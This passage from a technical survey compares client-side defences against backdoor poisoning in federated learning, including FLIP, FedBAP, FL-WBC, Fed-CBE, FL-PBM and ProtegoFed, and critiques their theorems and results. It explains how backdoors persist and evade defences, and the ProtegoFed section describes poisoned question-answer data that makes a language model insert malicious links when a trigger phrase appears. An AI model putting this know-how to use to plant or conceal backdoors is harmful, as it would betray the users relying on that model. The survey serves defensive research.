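The sparsity term limits the total change in pixel values, which can differ from limiting the number of changed pixels. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, turning a black three-by-three square white makes a total change of 9. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image makes a total change of 78.4, so the search would select the square if both worked. But adding 0.01 to every pixel makes a total change of only 7.84, which is less than that of the square.

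### Choosing ten pairs out of 90

Ten classes give 90 ordered source-target pairs, and Molina-Coronado considers searching all of them too computationally demanding. For each source class, the client therefore keeps only the target with the lowest sum of backdoor and clean terms, which leaves ten pairs.

However, the client has to calculate all nine sums to find the lowest, and each sum requires a candidate trigger, so it still has to score all 90 pairs. The clean term is the same for all nine targets, so only the backdoor term affects the choice. How much work this saves depends on how early the client can tell the targets apart, which Molina-Coronado does not specify. If it has to finish every search before comparing them, it saves nothing. If a complete search takes 100 steps per pair, all 90 pairs take 9,000 steps. If ten steps per pair are enough to rank the targets, the client needs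 900 steps for the ranking and another 900 to finish searching the ten chosen pairs, which is a fifth of the 9,000.

The heuristic also always returns a target, even if the model has no backdoor. Some handwritten 4s look much like 9s, so a client may find that 4 to 9 is the easiest change while the attacker's backdoor from 4 to 0 is still weak. The client repeats the search every round, which gives it more chances to find the real trigger as the backdoor gets stronger. But in a 50-round test, searching only the final model would take a fiftieth of the work, and Molina-Coronado does not report whether the earlier searches improve the result.

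### Patching at the end of training

After the last round, the client adds each trigger it has found to its images of the corresponding source class. It then fine-tunes the global model on these images and its clean ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{|D^{p}|}\sum_{(x^{p},y)\in D^{p}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{p}),y\big)$$

This is nearly the attacker's own training objective, except that the images with triggers, D^p, have their correct labels y instead of the target label. The triggers stay on the client's device, so attackers cannot see which patterns the client has patched and use that to design others.

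The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a small network and 50 rounds of training, with 40% of clients malicious. The attacks included model replacement, distributed triggers and Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in weights that honest clients' updates rarely change. LFighter, a server-side defence, sorts the updates into two clusters and discards the denser one, on the assumption that attackers with a common goal send similar updates. The table gives main-task accuracy and attack success rate in percent.

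| Test | Attack | No defence | LFighter | Client-side patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | Model replacement | 96.9 / 98.6 | 96.8 / 0 | 95.3 / 0.6 |
| | Distributed trigger | 96.9 / 98.7 | 97.0 / 0 | 96.1 / 2.2 |
| | Neurotoxin | 95.5 / 10.2 | 96.9 / 0 | 95.1 / 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | Model replacement | 86.1 / 97.3 | 86.5 / 0 | 86.3 / 3.9 |
| | Distributed trigger | 86.4 / 97.6 | 86.6 / 0 | 86.3 / 0.7 |
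| | Neurotoxin | 84.1 / 1.6 | 86.0 / 0 | 85.4 / 0 |
| MNIST, non-IID | Model replacement | 97.8 / 99.1 | 97.9 / 99.1 | 95.4 / 6.4 |
| | Distributed trigger | 97.8 / 99.2 | 98.0 / 99.0 | 96.4 / 4.2 |
| | Neurotoxin | 97.6 / 83.6 | 97.7 / 0 | 95.8 / 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | Model replacement | 86.9 / 98.4 | 85.2 / 98.4 | 86.7 / 0.4 |
| | Distributed trigger | 85.8 / 98.8 | 86.2 / 98.8 | 84.6 / 0.2 |
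| | Neurotoxin | 85.7 / 56.4 | 85.6 / 68.5 | 83.3 / 0.4 |

On IID data, LFighter stopped every attack and was usually a little more accurate, so a server that can see individual updates had no need for patching. On non-IID data, LFighter failed in five of six tests, while patching never left an attack success rate above 6.4%. Molina-Coronado's conclusion gives the limit as 3%, but three of the 12 results exceed it. The loss of accuracy from patching is clearest on non-IID MNIST under model replacement, where accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.4% and the model made more than twice as many errors.

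The non-IID tests also had 20 clients instead of 100, so each client had five times as many images on average. This should make both the search and the fine-tuning easier, so the difference between the two settings is not due only to the uneven data.

The tests also do not compare patching with ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Honest clients patch the model after the attackers have lost their influence, and fine-tuning alone can weaken a backdoor under these conditions, as it did in the speech-recognition test of *Fine-Pruning*. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from the reconstructed triggers. Molina-Coronado did not test semantic triggers or an attacker who knew that clients would patch the model.

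### Hardening the model throughout training

In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), honest clients patch the model in every round they take part in and send the result to the server as their ordinary update. Averaging then spreads the repair to all clients, but malicious clients can undo some of it in the same round.

FLIP's triggers replace pixels instead of adding to them. An altered image is (1 − m)·x + m·δ, where δ is now the replacement pattern and each value of the mask m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the pattern is blended into the original pixel. The distance between classes s and t is the size of the smallest mask that makes the model classify images of s as t. FLIP tries to increase these distances so that no small trigger can change the model's classification.

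When the server first selects a client, the client searches for one pattern per target label that works on images of all other classes, which takes 10 searches instead of 90. During these searches, it records how much the loss changes for each source class, uses this to estimate the distances between classes, and stores the estimates for later rounds. It then hardens the pairs with the largest estimated distances, because these should improve the most. Molina-Coronado's client instead selects the easiest change, because its goal is to find the attacker's pair.

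If the client has more than five images of each class in a pair, it searches for triggers in both directions. If it has enough images of only one class, it searches from that class to the other. It then trains the model on its clean images and the altered ones, all with correct labels.

In the final step, when the model is in use, the user rejects any prediction whose probability is below a threshold, because hardening often lowers the model's confidence on triggered inputs without changing its prediction. The threshold was 30% for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 40% for CIFAR-10.

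In the main test, four of the ten clients in every round were malicious, and they attacked continuously after the model converged. The table again gives main-task accuracy and attack success rate as percentages.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 / 100.0 | 80.4 / 100.0 | 77.8 / 84.7 |
| Rejection only | 96.9 / 51.8 | 79.7 / 98.5 | 72.9 / 83.1 |
| Hardening only | 97.2 / 22.4 | 78.8 / 30.7 | 75.3 / 52.5 |
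| FLIP (both) | 96.6 / 1.9 | 73.0 / 17.7 | 71.3 / 22.9 |
| Krum | 97.6 / 0.1 | 73.2 / 20.0 | 40.3 / 18.8 |

Hardening accounted for most of the drop in attack success, but without rejection the attack still succeeded more than half the time on CIFAR-10. Rejection also discards ordinary inputs. When Zhang, Tao and colleagues raised the threshold on MNIST to 70%, the attack success rate fell below 1%, but accuracy fell to 88.9%.

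They write that all existing defences failed against this attack, but their own figures for Krum contradict this. Krum did better than FLIP on MNIST by both measures and about as well on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy was far too low only on CIFAR-10. The other eight server-side defences did much worse on at least two of the three datasets.

When each attacker took part in only one round, FLIP reduced the attack success rate to between 0.1% and 7.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, seven of the nine server-side defences achieved a lower rate than FLIP.

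### What FLIP's theorem guarantees

Zhang, Tao and colleagues describe FLIP as provable. Their proof covers a model with a single layer of weights and a federation of two clients, one honest and one malicious. Let ΔW be the difference that hardening makes to the global model's weights, so that (xΔW)_t is the change in the score of label t on input x. The loss L with respect to some label y then changes within these limits:

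$$\min_t\,(x\Delta W)_t-(x\Delta W)_y\;\le\;L'-L\;\le\;\max_t\,(x\Delta W)_t-(x\Delta W)_y$$

For a triggered input, y is the attacker's target, and the defender wants this loss to rise. Suppose hardening changes the target's score by −2, the correct label's score by +1 and all other scores by between −1 and 0. The target's change is the most negative, so the lower limit on the change in loss is −2 − (−2) = 0, and the loss cannot fall. If some other label's score had changed by −3, the lower limit would be −1. The loss might still rise, but the inequality would not rule out a fall.

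By the second theorem, the lower limit is at least zero if no pixel of the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one by more than a certain amount. But the lower limit can never be above zero, because the smallest change cannot be larger than the target's change. The condition therefore holds only if hardening lowers the target's score at least as much as every other score on every triggered input.

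A higher loss need not lower the attack success rate, although Zhang, Tao and colleagues conclude that it must. If the target label's probability falls from 99% to 90%, the loss rises but the attack still succeeds. Rejection helps only when the probability falls below the threshold. A client also can't check whether its trigger is close enough without the real one to compare it with. The theorem gives a reason to expect accurate triggers to help, but not a practical guarantee that they will.

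The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In a test that matched the theorem's setting, FLIP cut the attack success rate from 64% to about 5%. On CIFAR-10, a single-round attack succeeded 80% of the time with no defence. Training with the real trigger reduced this to 2.6%, and training with reconstructed triggers reduced it to 7.8%. Training with random patterns had no effect, so the search for triggers was essential, at least in this test.

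### One mask for all clients

Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, start from the observation that a backdoored model relies on the trigger instead of the image as a whole. They have clients train against a pattern in the same place as the trigger that disrupts the model even more. They call the resulting training signal a "benign adversarial perturbation". The word "benign" refers to its purpose, since the images keep their correct labels. The defence starts halfway through training, in round 100 of 200:

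1. Each client searches for a small trigger for every possible target class. It keeps the smallest mask whose trigger works at least 90% of the time and sends it to the server.
2. The server averages the masks, sets every value of 0.5 or more to 1 and all others to 0, and returns the result to the clients.
3. Each client fills this common mask with a pattern of its own. It chooses the pattern that most changes the direction of the last hidden layer's output.
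4. In every later round, the selected clients first train on their own images with this pattern and the correct labels, and then on their ordinary images. They send the server their update and the average loss from the first stage.
5. The server adjusts a scaling factor that multiplies this loss in the next round. When the loss falls, the factor grows faster, so that the training doesn't lose its effect while the attackers keep restoring the backdoor.

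The clients therefore do all the work that needs data, and the server only combines masks and adjusts one number. Unlike in Molina-Coronado's method, the clients reveal where they have found a possible trigger.

The main tests used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a 5×5-pixel trigger. BadNets uses a fixed patch, LP poisons only the layers that matter most for the backdoor, and A3FL keeps adjusting its trigger so that the trigger survives attempts to unlearn it. The table gives main-task accuracy and the average attack success rate over the last 20 rounds, for one of the two networks tested on CIFAR-10.

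| Dataset and attack | No defence | FLIP | FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 85.8 / 97.9 | 86.0 / 4.4 | 90.0 / 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, LP | 75.0 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 8.6 | 78.6 / 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, A3FL | 86.2 / 100.0 | 85.8 / 100.0 | 89.3 / 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, A3FL | 58.4 / 100.0 | 58.2 / 100.0 | 63.1 / 2.6 |

FLIP worked well against the first two attacks but had no effect on A3FL. Zhang, Tao and colleagues had also tested an adaptive attacker, but it only reconstructed triggers in the same way as honest clients and added them to its training. FLIP kept that attack's success rate below 19%, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60%. A3FL is a much better test because it accounts for how the defence will change the model. Yan and colleagues do not mention FLIP's rejection threshold, so they may have tested FLIP without it. On Fashion-MNIST, FLIP reduced A3FL's average success rate to 15%,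 but the rate still reached 94% in at least one round.

FedBAP improved accuracy in all of these tests, which is unusual for a defence. Yan and colleagues attribute this to more robust features, but a simpler explanation is that FedBAP's clients train more, making ten extra passes over their data in every round on top of the usual two. The improvement doesn't depend on removing the backdoor, because a version without the scaling factor and the optimised pattern was still almost three points more accurate than having no defence, even though the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

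The scaling factor was crucial. Without it, the BadNets attack success rate was 97%. Replacing the optimised pattern with a random one raised the rate only from 1.6% to 2.3%. FLIP's random triggers had failed, but they also had random shapes. Together, these results suggest that knowing where the trigger is matters more to a client than knowing what it looks like.

The right amount of scaling depends on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack would have to guess how much to use. When 40% of clients were malicious, Yan and colleagues increased the step size from 1 to 1.5 for LP and to 3 for A3FL. The A3FL backdoor returned with smaller steps, and accuracy fell noticeably with a step size of 4.

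The common mask can also lose the attacker's patch if too few clients find it. If 60 of 100 clients find the patch, its pixels average about 0.6 and stay in the mask. If only 45 find it and the others find different patterns, the pixels average 0.45 and the server removes them. This might easily happen with strongly non-IID data, because clients with different classes may find different patterns. The main tests were only mildly non-IID, with a setting of 0.9, where 1.0 means IID. Malicious clients also receive the mask, and the clients calculate it only once, so an attacker could move the trigger elsewhere after round 100.

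### When the search misses the backdoor

All three methods look for one small pattern that works on many images. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoor detection, found this approach effective in more than half of the programme's test rounds. The difficult cases it lists include triggers that are large, inconsistent or similar to ordinary features, and models with several triggers for the same target.

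*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) already noted trigger size as a problem in its review of the early methods, and *Isolate Trigger* (2025) still describes triggers that cover the whole image as much harder to detect and repair. This is partly because the sparsity term penalises large triggers, even when the attacker used one. FLIP handled triggers up to eight times the original size, but only in single-round attacks on MNIST.

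Semantic triggers are difficult for a different reason. No single mask can paint racing stripes on cars that appear at different angles and in different places. A client might still find a patch that affects the model in a similar way, but none of the three methods has been shown to do this. The same applies to triggers that change with each input. Zhang, Tao and colleagues considered only fixed patches and left triggers based on reflections or combined features to future work. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) also reports significant difficulties with triggers made up of several parts.

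An attacker can make even a small trigger hard to find. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes one method that makes the search harder without weakening the backdoor much, and another that trains the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger. A search that works by small improvements then gets little signal that it is close to the trigger.

Finding a working pattern doesn't guarantee a complete repair either. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that many different patterns lead to the same region of a model's hidden-layer outputs. After several defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other patterns still worked more than 90% of the time. Some of that success may be unrelated to the backdoor, because small changes tailored to each image can fool clean models too. The researchers therefore checked whether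 their patterns shifted the hidden-layer outputs in the same direction as the original trigger.

Their method requires the original trigger and access to the repaired model. Under FLIP and FedBAP, a malicious client has both, since it receives the hardened global model in later rounds. Under Molina-Coronado's method, the patched copy stays on the honest client's device, so the attacker would have to develop a new pattern on the unpatched global model and hope that it also works on the patched one.

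Missing classes limit the search, because a client without images of dogs can't search for a trigger that makes the model classify dogs as horses. If the attacker's trigger works on every class, the client can find it with other images, but if it works only on dogs, the client will probably miss it. FLIP and FedBAP can partly make up for this, because other clients' training also changes the global model. A client that patches only its own copy doesn't get this help.

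A missing target class is less of an obstacle to the trigger search, since the client needs only the label "horse" and no pictures of horses. But patching trains the model on many images for which "horse" is the wrong answer and none for which it is right, so the client's copy may stop recognising real horses. As with FLAIN, the client's own accuracy test would not reveal this.

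## Changing local data and local training

FLIP and FedBAP change how honest clients train, but both depend on finding something like the attacker's trigger. A client can also defend without this search, either by training in a way that weakens any backdoor in the global model or by removing suspicious examples from its own data before training.

These approaches suit different threats. A malicious client ignores instructions to clean its data, so honest clients have to undo the damage through their own updates. But an honest client may hold examples that someone else has poisoned, such as product reviews from a public website. That client has good reason to filter its data, and a server that looks for unusual clients won't help much if every client has the same poisoned reviews.

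### Why a backdoor outlasts the attack

When attackers poison the global model in one round and then stay away, the backdoor often survives many rounds of honest training. *FL-WBC* explains this by comparing the actual global model G_t with the model G′_t that training would have produced without the attack. The difference, e_t = G_t − G′_t, is the attack's remaining effect.

In each step of local training, a client moves its weights w against the gradient of its loss F, multiplied by the learning rate η:

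$$w_{i+1}=w_i-\eta\,\nabla F(w_i)$$

Taking this step once from the poisoned weights w_i and once from the clean weights w′_i, and subtracting, gives

$$e_{i+1}=e_i-\eta\big[\nabla F(w_i)-\nabla F(w'_i)\big]\approx(I-\eta H_i)\,e_i$$

H_i is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights change. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. If m honest clients take n steps each and the server averages their models, the attack's effect after the round is

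$$e_{t+1}\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(I-\eta H_{k,i}\big)\Big]e_t$$

If He is zero on every client's data, the honest gradients are the same with and without the backdoor. Training then changes both models in the same way, so the difference between them stays the same and the backdoor keeps its full strength.

How quickly local training removes an attacker's change to a weight depends partly on the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose a model chooses between two labels, a neuron input x reaches the output through a weight w, and the model gives the correct label a probability of p. With the usual training loss, the second derivative for w is x²p(1 − p). If x is 3 and p is 0.9, the second derivative is 0.81. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes about 8% of the attacker's change, and 18% remains after 20 steps. If x is only 0.01, the second derivative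 is about 0.000009, and more than 99.9% of the change remains after 50 rounds of 20 steps.

A backdoor in dormant neurons lasts because honest data barely activate them. The second derivative is also small when p is close to 1, so when a model is already confident on ordinary inputs, training on them does little to correct even its active neurons. Neurotoxin exploits the same effect.

*FL-WBC* tested the explanation on Fashion-MNIST by measuring the average of He after each of ten attack rounds. The average was 3.56 after the first attack, which honest training soon undid. It was at most 0.07 after the other nine, and the attack's effect persisted. When the attackers added a loss term that pushed He towards zero, the average after the first attack fell to 1.06 and the attack's effect lasted longer.

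The derivation is an approximation for small changes, so it may not hold for scaled updates, which can be large. It still explains why non-IID data make the problem worse. A client with data from only a few classes trains fewer of the weights, which leaves more directions in which a backdoor can change the model without affecting the client's gradients.

### Adding noise to inactive weights

FL-WBC has honest clients disturb the weights that their own training hardly affects. Calculating the Hessian is out of the question, since a model with a million weights has a trillion second derivatives. The client instead looks at how much each weight's latest step differs from the step before. For every batch of training examples, it does the following:

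1. It draws a random number u for each weight from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.
2. It takes an ordinary training step.
3. From the second batch onwards, it subtracts each weight's previous step from the new one.
4. If the absolute difference is no larger than η|u|, it adds ηu to the weight. Otherwise it leaves the weight alone.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the client draws u = 0.3 for two weights, so the limit is 0.003. One weight moved by 0.0050 in the previous step and 0.0001 in this one. The difference of 0.0049 is above the limit, so the client adds no noise. The other weight moved by 0.0002 and then 0.0001. That difference is below the limit, so the client adds 0.003 to the weight, far more than training moved it.

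The difference between two steps only roughly approximates a second derivative, because it also depends on how far the weights moved and which examples were in the two batches. The client may therefore disturb some useful weights and miss some that carry the backdoor.

*FL-WBC* gives a guarantee for the method. If a is the round of the attack and no other attack follows, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_T-e_a\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{P\,n\,s}{m}\sum_{t=a+1}^{T}\eta_t^2\,\Lambda_t$$

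Here Λ_t is a lower bound on the squared size of the remaining effect in round t, and P is a scaling constant. The guarantee assumes that noise leaves the Hessian with almost no flat directions, which is what the defence is supposed to achieve. Noise added after a step can reduce flatness only by moving the weights to a less flat point, because it doesn't change the second derivatives at the original one. The inequality also shows only that the attack's effect has moved away from its original value, not that it has shrunk.

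A second theorem states that training still converges, but it requires a loss with a single minimum and a learning rate that falls over time. Neural networks do not have such a loss, and the experiments used a fixed learning rate of 0.01.

The experiments are more persuasive, although they did not use triggers. The attackers tried to make the model misclassify one or ten particular images. Five of the 100 clients were malicious. They attacked in about one round in ten, and all five trained alongside five honest clients in those rounds. *FL-WBC* counts the rounds until the model's confidence in the wrong label falls below 50%.

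With s = 0.4, this took at most five rounds on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two server-side defences, the median and the trimmed mean of each weight, needed more than ten. When FL-WBC was allowed to reduce main-task accuracy by up to 5%, it took one round on IID data and up to five on non-IID data. Reducing this to two rounds on non-IID data lowered accuracy by up to 15%. Adding noise to all weights, as differential privacy does, still hadn't removed the effect after three rounds, even with a 30% loss of accuracy. The paper's summary claims "nearly no accuracy drop", which understates these losses.

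*FL-WBC* argues that the defence also covers backdoors with triggers, because its derivation makes no assumption about the attacker's goal. This is reasonable as an explanation of why backdoors persist, but it doesn't show how much noise a trigger backdoor can withstand. The paper also argues that nobody can adapt to the defence because the noise is unpredictable. But an attacker doesn't need to predict the noise, since adding similar noise while training the backdoor might well make it more tolerant.

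### Changing the loss instead

Zhu, Roos and Chen (2023), in *LeadFL*, give honest clients an additional loss term that acts on the second derivatives. In general form, the client minimises

$$F(w)+\lambda\,R\big(H(w)\big)$$

where R is a penalty that depends on the Hessian and λ sets its weight relative to the ordinary loss. Zhu and colleagues describe the aim as a Hessian that is "nullified". Taken literally, this would be counterproductive under the formula from *FL-WBC*. If H were zero, I − ηH would equal I, and the backdoor would keep its full strength. To erase the backdoor, the whole factor I − ηH has to become small, which a penalty such as ‖I − ηH‖² would encourage.

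With a single weight and a learning rate of 0.01, the factor is 1 − 0.01h, where h is the second derivative. If h is 50, each step halves the attacker's change, and ten steps leave about 0.1% of it. If h rises above 200, the factor drops below −1 and each step makes the change larger. A penalty of this kind therefore needs a limit to keep training stable.

LeadFL works with a server-side defence and is meant for attacks that come in bursts. When a round includes unusually many malicious clients, the server-side defence can fail, and the honest clients then have to remove the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues report that LeadFL often reduced the attack success rate from more than 75% under leading server-side defences to less than 10%, on both IID and non-IID data. In their tests, it always reduced accuracy less than the other client-side defences did. They also provide a convergence analysis and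 a certified radius, a limit on the size of attack that the guarantee covers.

Other client-side training methods from these years had different aims. *FedDefender: Client-Side Attack-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2023, not the server-side FedDefender of Gill and colleagues) trains honest clients to tolerate poisoned updates and has them learn from the global model's predictions. In *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a loss term that makes the model's outputs less sensitive to changes in its weights. Combined with server-side defences, this raised accuracy by 0.15% to 9.83% under attacks that try to degrade the model's overall performance. A backdoor does not change ordinary predictions, so stabilising them would not necessarily remove it.

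### Attackers who return every round

FL-WBC and LeadFL do not need malicious clients to cooperate, but they need honest training to outpace the attack, which is harder when attackers participate repeatedly. In the main CIFAR-10 test of Dao and colleagues, 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 10 clients per round. Only about a third of rounds have no attacker, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is about 0.4%, so a defence that needs five in a row would rarely get them.

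A simple model shows what honest clients can still achieve. Let b be the strength of the backdoor, with 1 as the level the attacker wants. A share f of each round's clients is malicious and submits models with a strength of 1, without scaling. The others reduce the backdoor they receive to a share c of its strength. Then

$$b_{t+1}=(1-f)\,c\,b_t+f,\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad b=\frac{f}{1-(1-f)\,c}$$

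If 10% of clients are malicious and honest training removes nothing (c = 1), the backdoor reaches full strength. If honest clients remove 10% of it per round, it settles at 53% of full strength, and if they remove 90%, it settles at 11%. With 40% of clients malicious, it settles at 43% even if honest clients remove 90% per round. Honest clients therefore have to remove most of the backdoor in every round to keep it weak, and they cannot push b below the malicious share of clients, although attack success does not rise in proportion to b.

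*Fed-CBE* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mainly targets this gradual build-up over many rounds. Its method runs on the client and has three parts.

**Resetting layers.** The client periodically resets alternating layers deep in the network. This deletes backdoor weights even when clean data do not activate them and ordinary training therefore leaves them unchanged. In the example of one malicious client in ten, an unscaled backdoor reaches 41% of its intended strength after five rounds. If the nine honest clients then reset the layer that carries it, the average keeps only the 10% contributed by the attacker.

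Honest clients would probably all have to reset a layer to the same values, because McMahan and colleagues found that averaging networks that start from different random weights works badly. An attacker can also rebuild the backdoor between resets or put it in layers not yet due for a reset. Alternating which layers are reset limits how long the backdoor can stay in any one layer.

**Indiscriminate forgetting.** The client trains the model to spread its remaining probability evenly over all the wrong labels. If p_c is the probability of label c and y is the correct label, one way to write this is to maximise the entropy

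$$-\sum_{c\neq y}q_c\log q_c,\qquad q_c=\frac{p_c}{1-p_y}$$

Suppose the model assigns a picture a 90% probability of being a dog, 8% of being a horse, and 2% spread across eight other labels. The client trains it towards about 1.1% for each of the nine wrong labels. This weakens any general tendency towards the attacker's target, without the client having to know the trigger or the target. But a backdoor that only the trigger activates will not show up on clean pictures, which is probably why the method also needs resets.

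**Learning from older models.** Resetting layers also destroys useful weights. To restore them, the client uses knowledge distillation, training the model to reproduce the output probabilities of its own earlier local models. These older models may contain the backdoor, since they started from global models that were possibly poisoned, but on clean images they should mostly pass on their ordinary behaviour. Distillation could partly undo the forgetting step, because an older model may have learned that dogs look more like horses than like trucks, and distillation would teach this again.

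In tests on three datasets and several network architectures, the attack success rate was close to zero in most settings and stayed very low when a large share of clients was malicious. Li, Shen and colleagues report no loss of main-task accuracy. That would be a considerable advantage over FL-WBC. It must depend heavily on the distillation step, since the resets alone discard part of what the model has learned. Malicious clients will not reset anything, but under the simple model above this should matter little as long as they are a small minority and do not scale their updates.

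### Removing poisoned images before training

All of these methods repair the model after poisoned training. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *FL-PBM*, try to prevent such training by having each client clean its images first. The client goes through its data one class at a time:

1. It adds a harmless pattern, which the paper calls a benign trigger, to the images of the class.
2. It uses principal component analysis, as CrowdGuard does for models, to reduce each image to a few numbers.
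3. It fits two overlapping bell-shaped clusters to these positions (a Gaussian mixture model) and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious.
4. It checks how well the clusters separate, and accepts the result only if the score is above 0.9.
5. It takes the harmless pattern out again and discards the suspicious images.
6. It blurs part of some remaining images, choosing those closest to the discarded cluster.

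The score in step 4 is the silhouette coefficient. For an image whose average distance is a to the others in its own cluster and b to those in the other cluster, it equals

$$\psi=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the client averages it over all images. If a is 1, b has to be more than 10 to reach 0.9. This is a strict requirement, so a class that merely includes some daytime and some night-time photographs will usually pass through untouched. A faint trigger may pass through for the same reason.

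It is unclear what the harmless pattern contributes. Wehbi and colleagues say that it provides a consistent baseline and makes the data easier to separate. But principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average image, and if the client has added the same pattern τ to every image, the pattern disappears again:

$$(x+\tau)-(\mu+\tau)=x-\mu$$

The pattern can have an effect only if it covers existing pixels or if the client adds it to only some images. Wehbi and colleagues do not test the method without the pattern.

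The blurring step has a similar problem. The client locates the trigger by applying principal component analysis to the discarded images and marking the pixels that dominate the main direction. Wehbi and colleagues expect these pixels to show the trigger, because all the discarded images share it. However, the analysis highlights pixels that vary between images, and an identical patch in the same corner hardly varies. The good results may therefore come mainly from discarding the suspicious cluster.

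The filtering step works only if most images with a given label are clean. Suppose a client has 150 images per class, and the attacker adds a trigger to 70% of the images in one class and relabels them as the target class. The target class then has 150 clean images and 105 poisoned ones, and the filter can discard the poisoned cluster. If the attacker does this to a second class as well, using the same trigger, the target class has 210 poisoned images, and the filter would discard the clean ones.

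The tests used ten classes from a German traffic-sign dataset and ten from a Belgian one, and 30% of the clients in every round were malicious. The trigger was a half-transparent triangle in a corner of the image. In some tests all attackers used the same trigger, and in others they used several triggers for the same target. The table gives approximate main-task accuracy and attack success rate with FL-PBM after 200 rounds, in percent.

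| Data | One trigger | Several triggers |
|---|---|---|
| German signs, IID | 93 / 5 | 93 / below 5 |
| Belgian signs, IID | 97 / 0 | 96 / 0 |
| German signs, non-IID | 90 / 0 | 86 / 0 |
| Belgian signs, non-IID | 89 / 0 | 86 / 0 |

Without a defence, the attack success rate was usually above 90%. With RDFL, a server-side defence that compares updates, it was still about 20 to 30% on the German IID data after 100 rounds. FL-PBM reduced accuracy somewhat on non-IID data. Halfway through the single-trigger test on German signs, accuracy was just above 85%, compared with about 90% without a defence.

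These results assume that malicious clients clean their data too. To enforce this, Wehbi and colleagues place the filter in a trusted execution environment. The environment would also have to ensure that the client trains only on the filtered data, because an attacker could otherwise let the filter run and then train on the original images. If malicious clients don't run the filter, FL-PBM offers no protection against them, since honest clients with clean images have nothing to remove. FL-PBM sends the server only the ordinary updates.

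### Poisoned examples at many honest clients

*ProtegoFed* covers the case where filtering makes most sense. Several organisations jointly fine-tune a language model on questions and answers collected from their users, some of whom submitted poisoned examples. From these examples the model learns, for instance, to add a malicious link to its answer whenever a question contains a certain phrase.

When all clients had the same share of poisoned examples, the backdoor began to appear at only about 2% and was strong at about 10%. GraCeFul, an earlier method for data held in one place, works much less well when each client uses it alone, because a single client has too few examples to show a clear difference between clean and poisoned ones. With ten clients, it found 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded 22% to 92% of the time.

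ProtegoFed therefore lets clients combine what they find. It runs once, before the first round of training:

1. For each of its examples, the client calculates the gradient of a small set of weights in the model's last layer. It converts the gradient into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in image compression.
2. It reduces these values to two dimensions and sorts the examples into clusters using two different algorithms. It keeps the result with the higher silhouette score. If both scores are low (one below 0.2 and the other below 0.4), it treats all examples as clean.
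3. It sends the server the centre of its largest cluster, calculated from the original frequency values.
4. The server sorts these centres into clusters, averages those in the largest one and sends the result to all clients.
5. Each client adds this global centre to its own examples and clusters them again. It trains only on the examples that end up in the same cluster as the global centre.

Gradients help separate poisoned examples from clean ones because a backdoor makes the model give the same answer to many different questions. The model learns this simple pattern faster than the varied answers to ordinary questions, and the difference appears in the low frequencies of the gradients.

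Suppose 60% of one client's examples are poisoned. Its largest cluster consists of poisoned examples, so on its own the client would discard the clean ones. But the cluster's centre lies far from those of the other 24 clients, so the server leaves it out when computing the global centre. The global centre then falls among the client's clean examples, and the client discards the poisoned 60%.

If poisoned examples dominate at most clients, the global centre will represent them, and all clients will discard their clean data instead of the poisoned data. ProtegoFed can handle a few badly poisoned clients, but it needs clean examples to dominate at most clients.

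The main tests of ProtegoFed had 25 clients with equal data distributions, and 10% of the data was poisoned. There were 16 tests, covering four kinds of trigger on each of four question-answering datasets. ProtegoFed found at least 92% of the poisoned examples in every test and all of them in 14, and the attack success rate was zero in all 16. Accuracy was higher than without a defence in nine tests and never fell by more than one percentage point.

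The table compares results on WebQA, the dataset on which GraCeFul performed worst overall. It gives the share of ordinary questions answered exactly right, then the attack success rate. FreqFed is a server-side defence that filters out malicious clients.

| Trigger | No defence | FreqFed | GraCeFul | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 46.4 / 98.1 | 44.0 / 98.2 | 44.0 / 79.7 | 45.4 / 0 |
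| A fixed sentence | 45.7 / 95.4 | 45.8 / 98.9 | 43.4 / 31.9 | 45.3 / 0 |
| Words in several parts of the prompt | 45.1 / 21.5 | 43.9 / 6.3 | 42.7 / 30.3 | 45.3 / 0 |
| Biblical style | 41.6 / 92.3 | 44.0 / 93.3 | 45.2 / 30.3 | 45.6 / 0 |

FreqFed had little effect on three of the four triggers because no client stood out from the others. ProtegoFed did worst on the trigger that placed words in several parts of the prompt. It missed 8% of the poisoned examples there, and about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean. The attack still failed because too few poisoned examples remained.

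However, every poisoned example in these tests had the same fixed target text, which should make their gradients unusually alike. An attacker who wanted varied answers, such as biased opinions in different words, would probably be harder to detect.

Unlike FL-PBM, ProtegoFed sends additional information to the server. It uses the centre instead of individual gradients because the centre does not correspond to any real example. However, the cosine transform is reversible, so the centre still amounts to an average gradient, which reveals more about each example when a client has very few.

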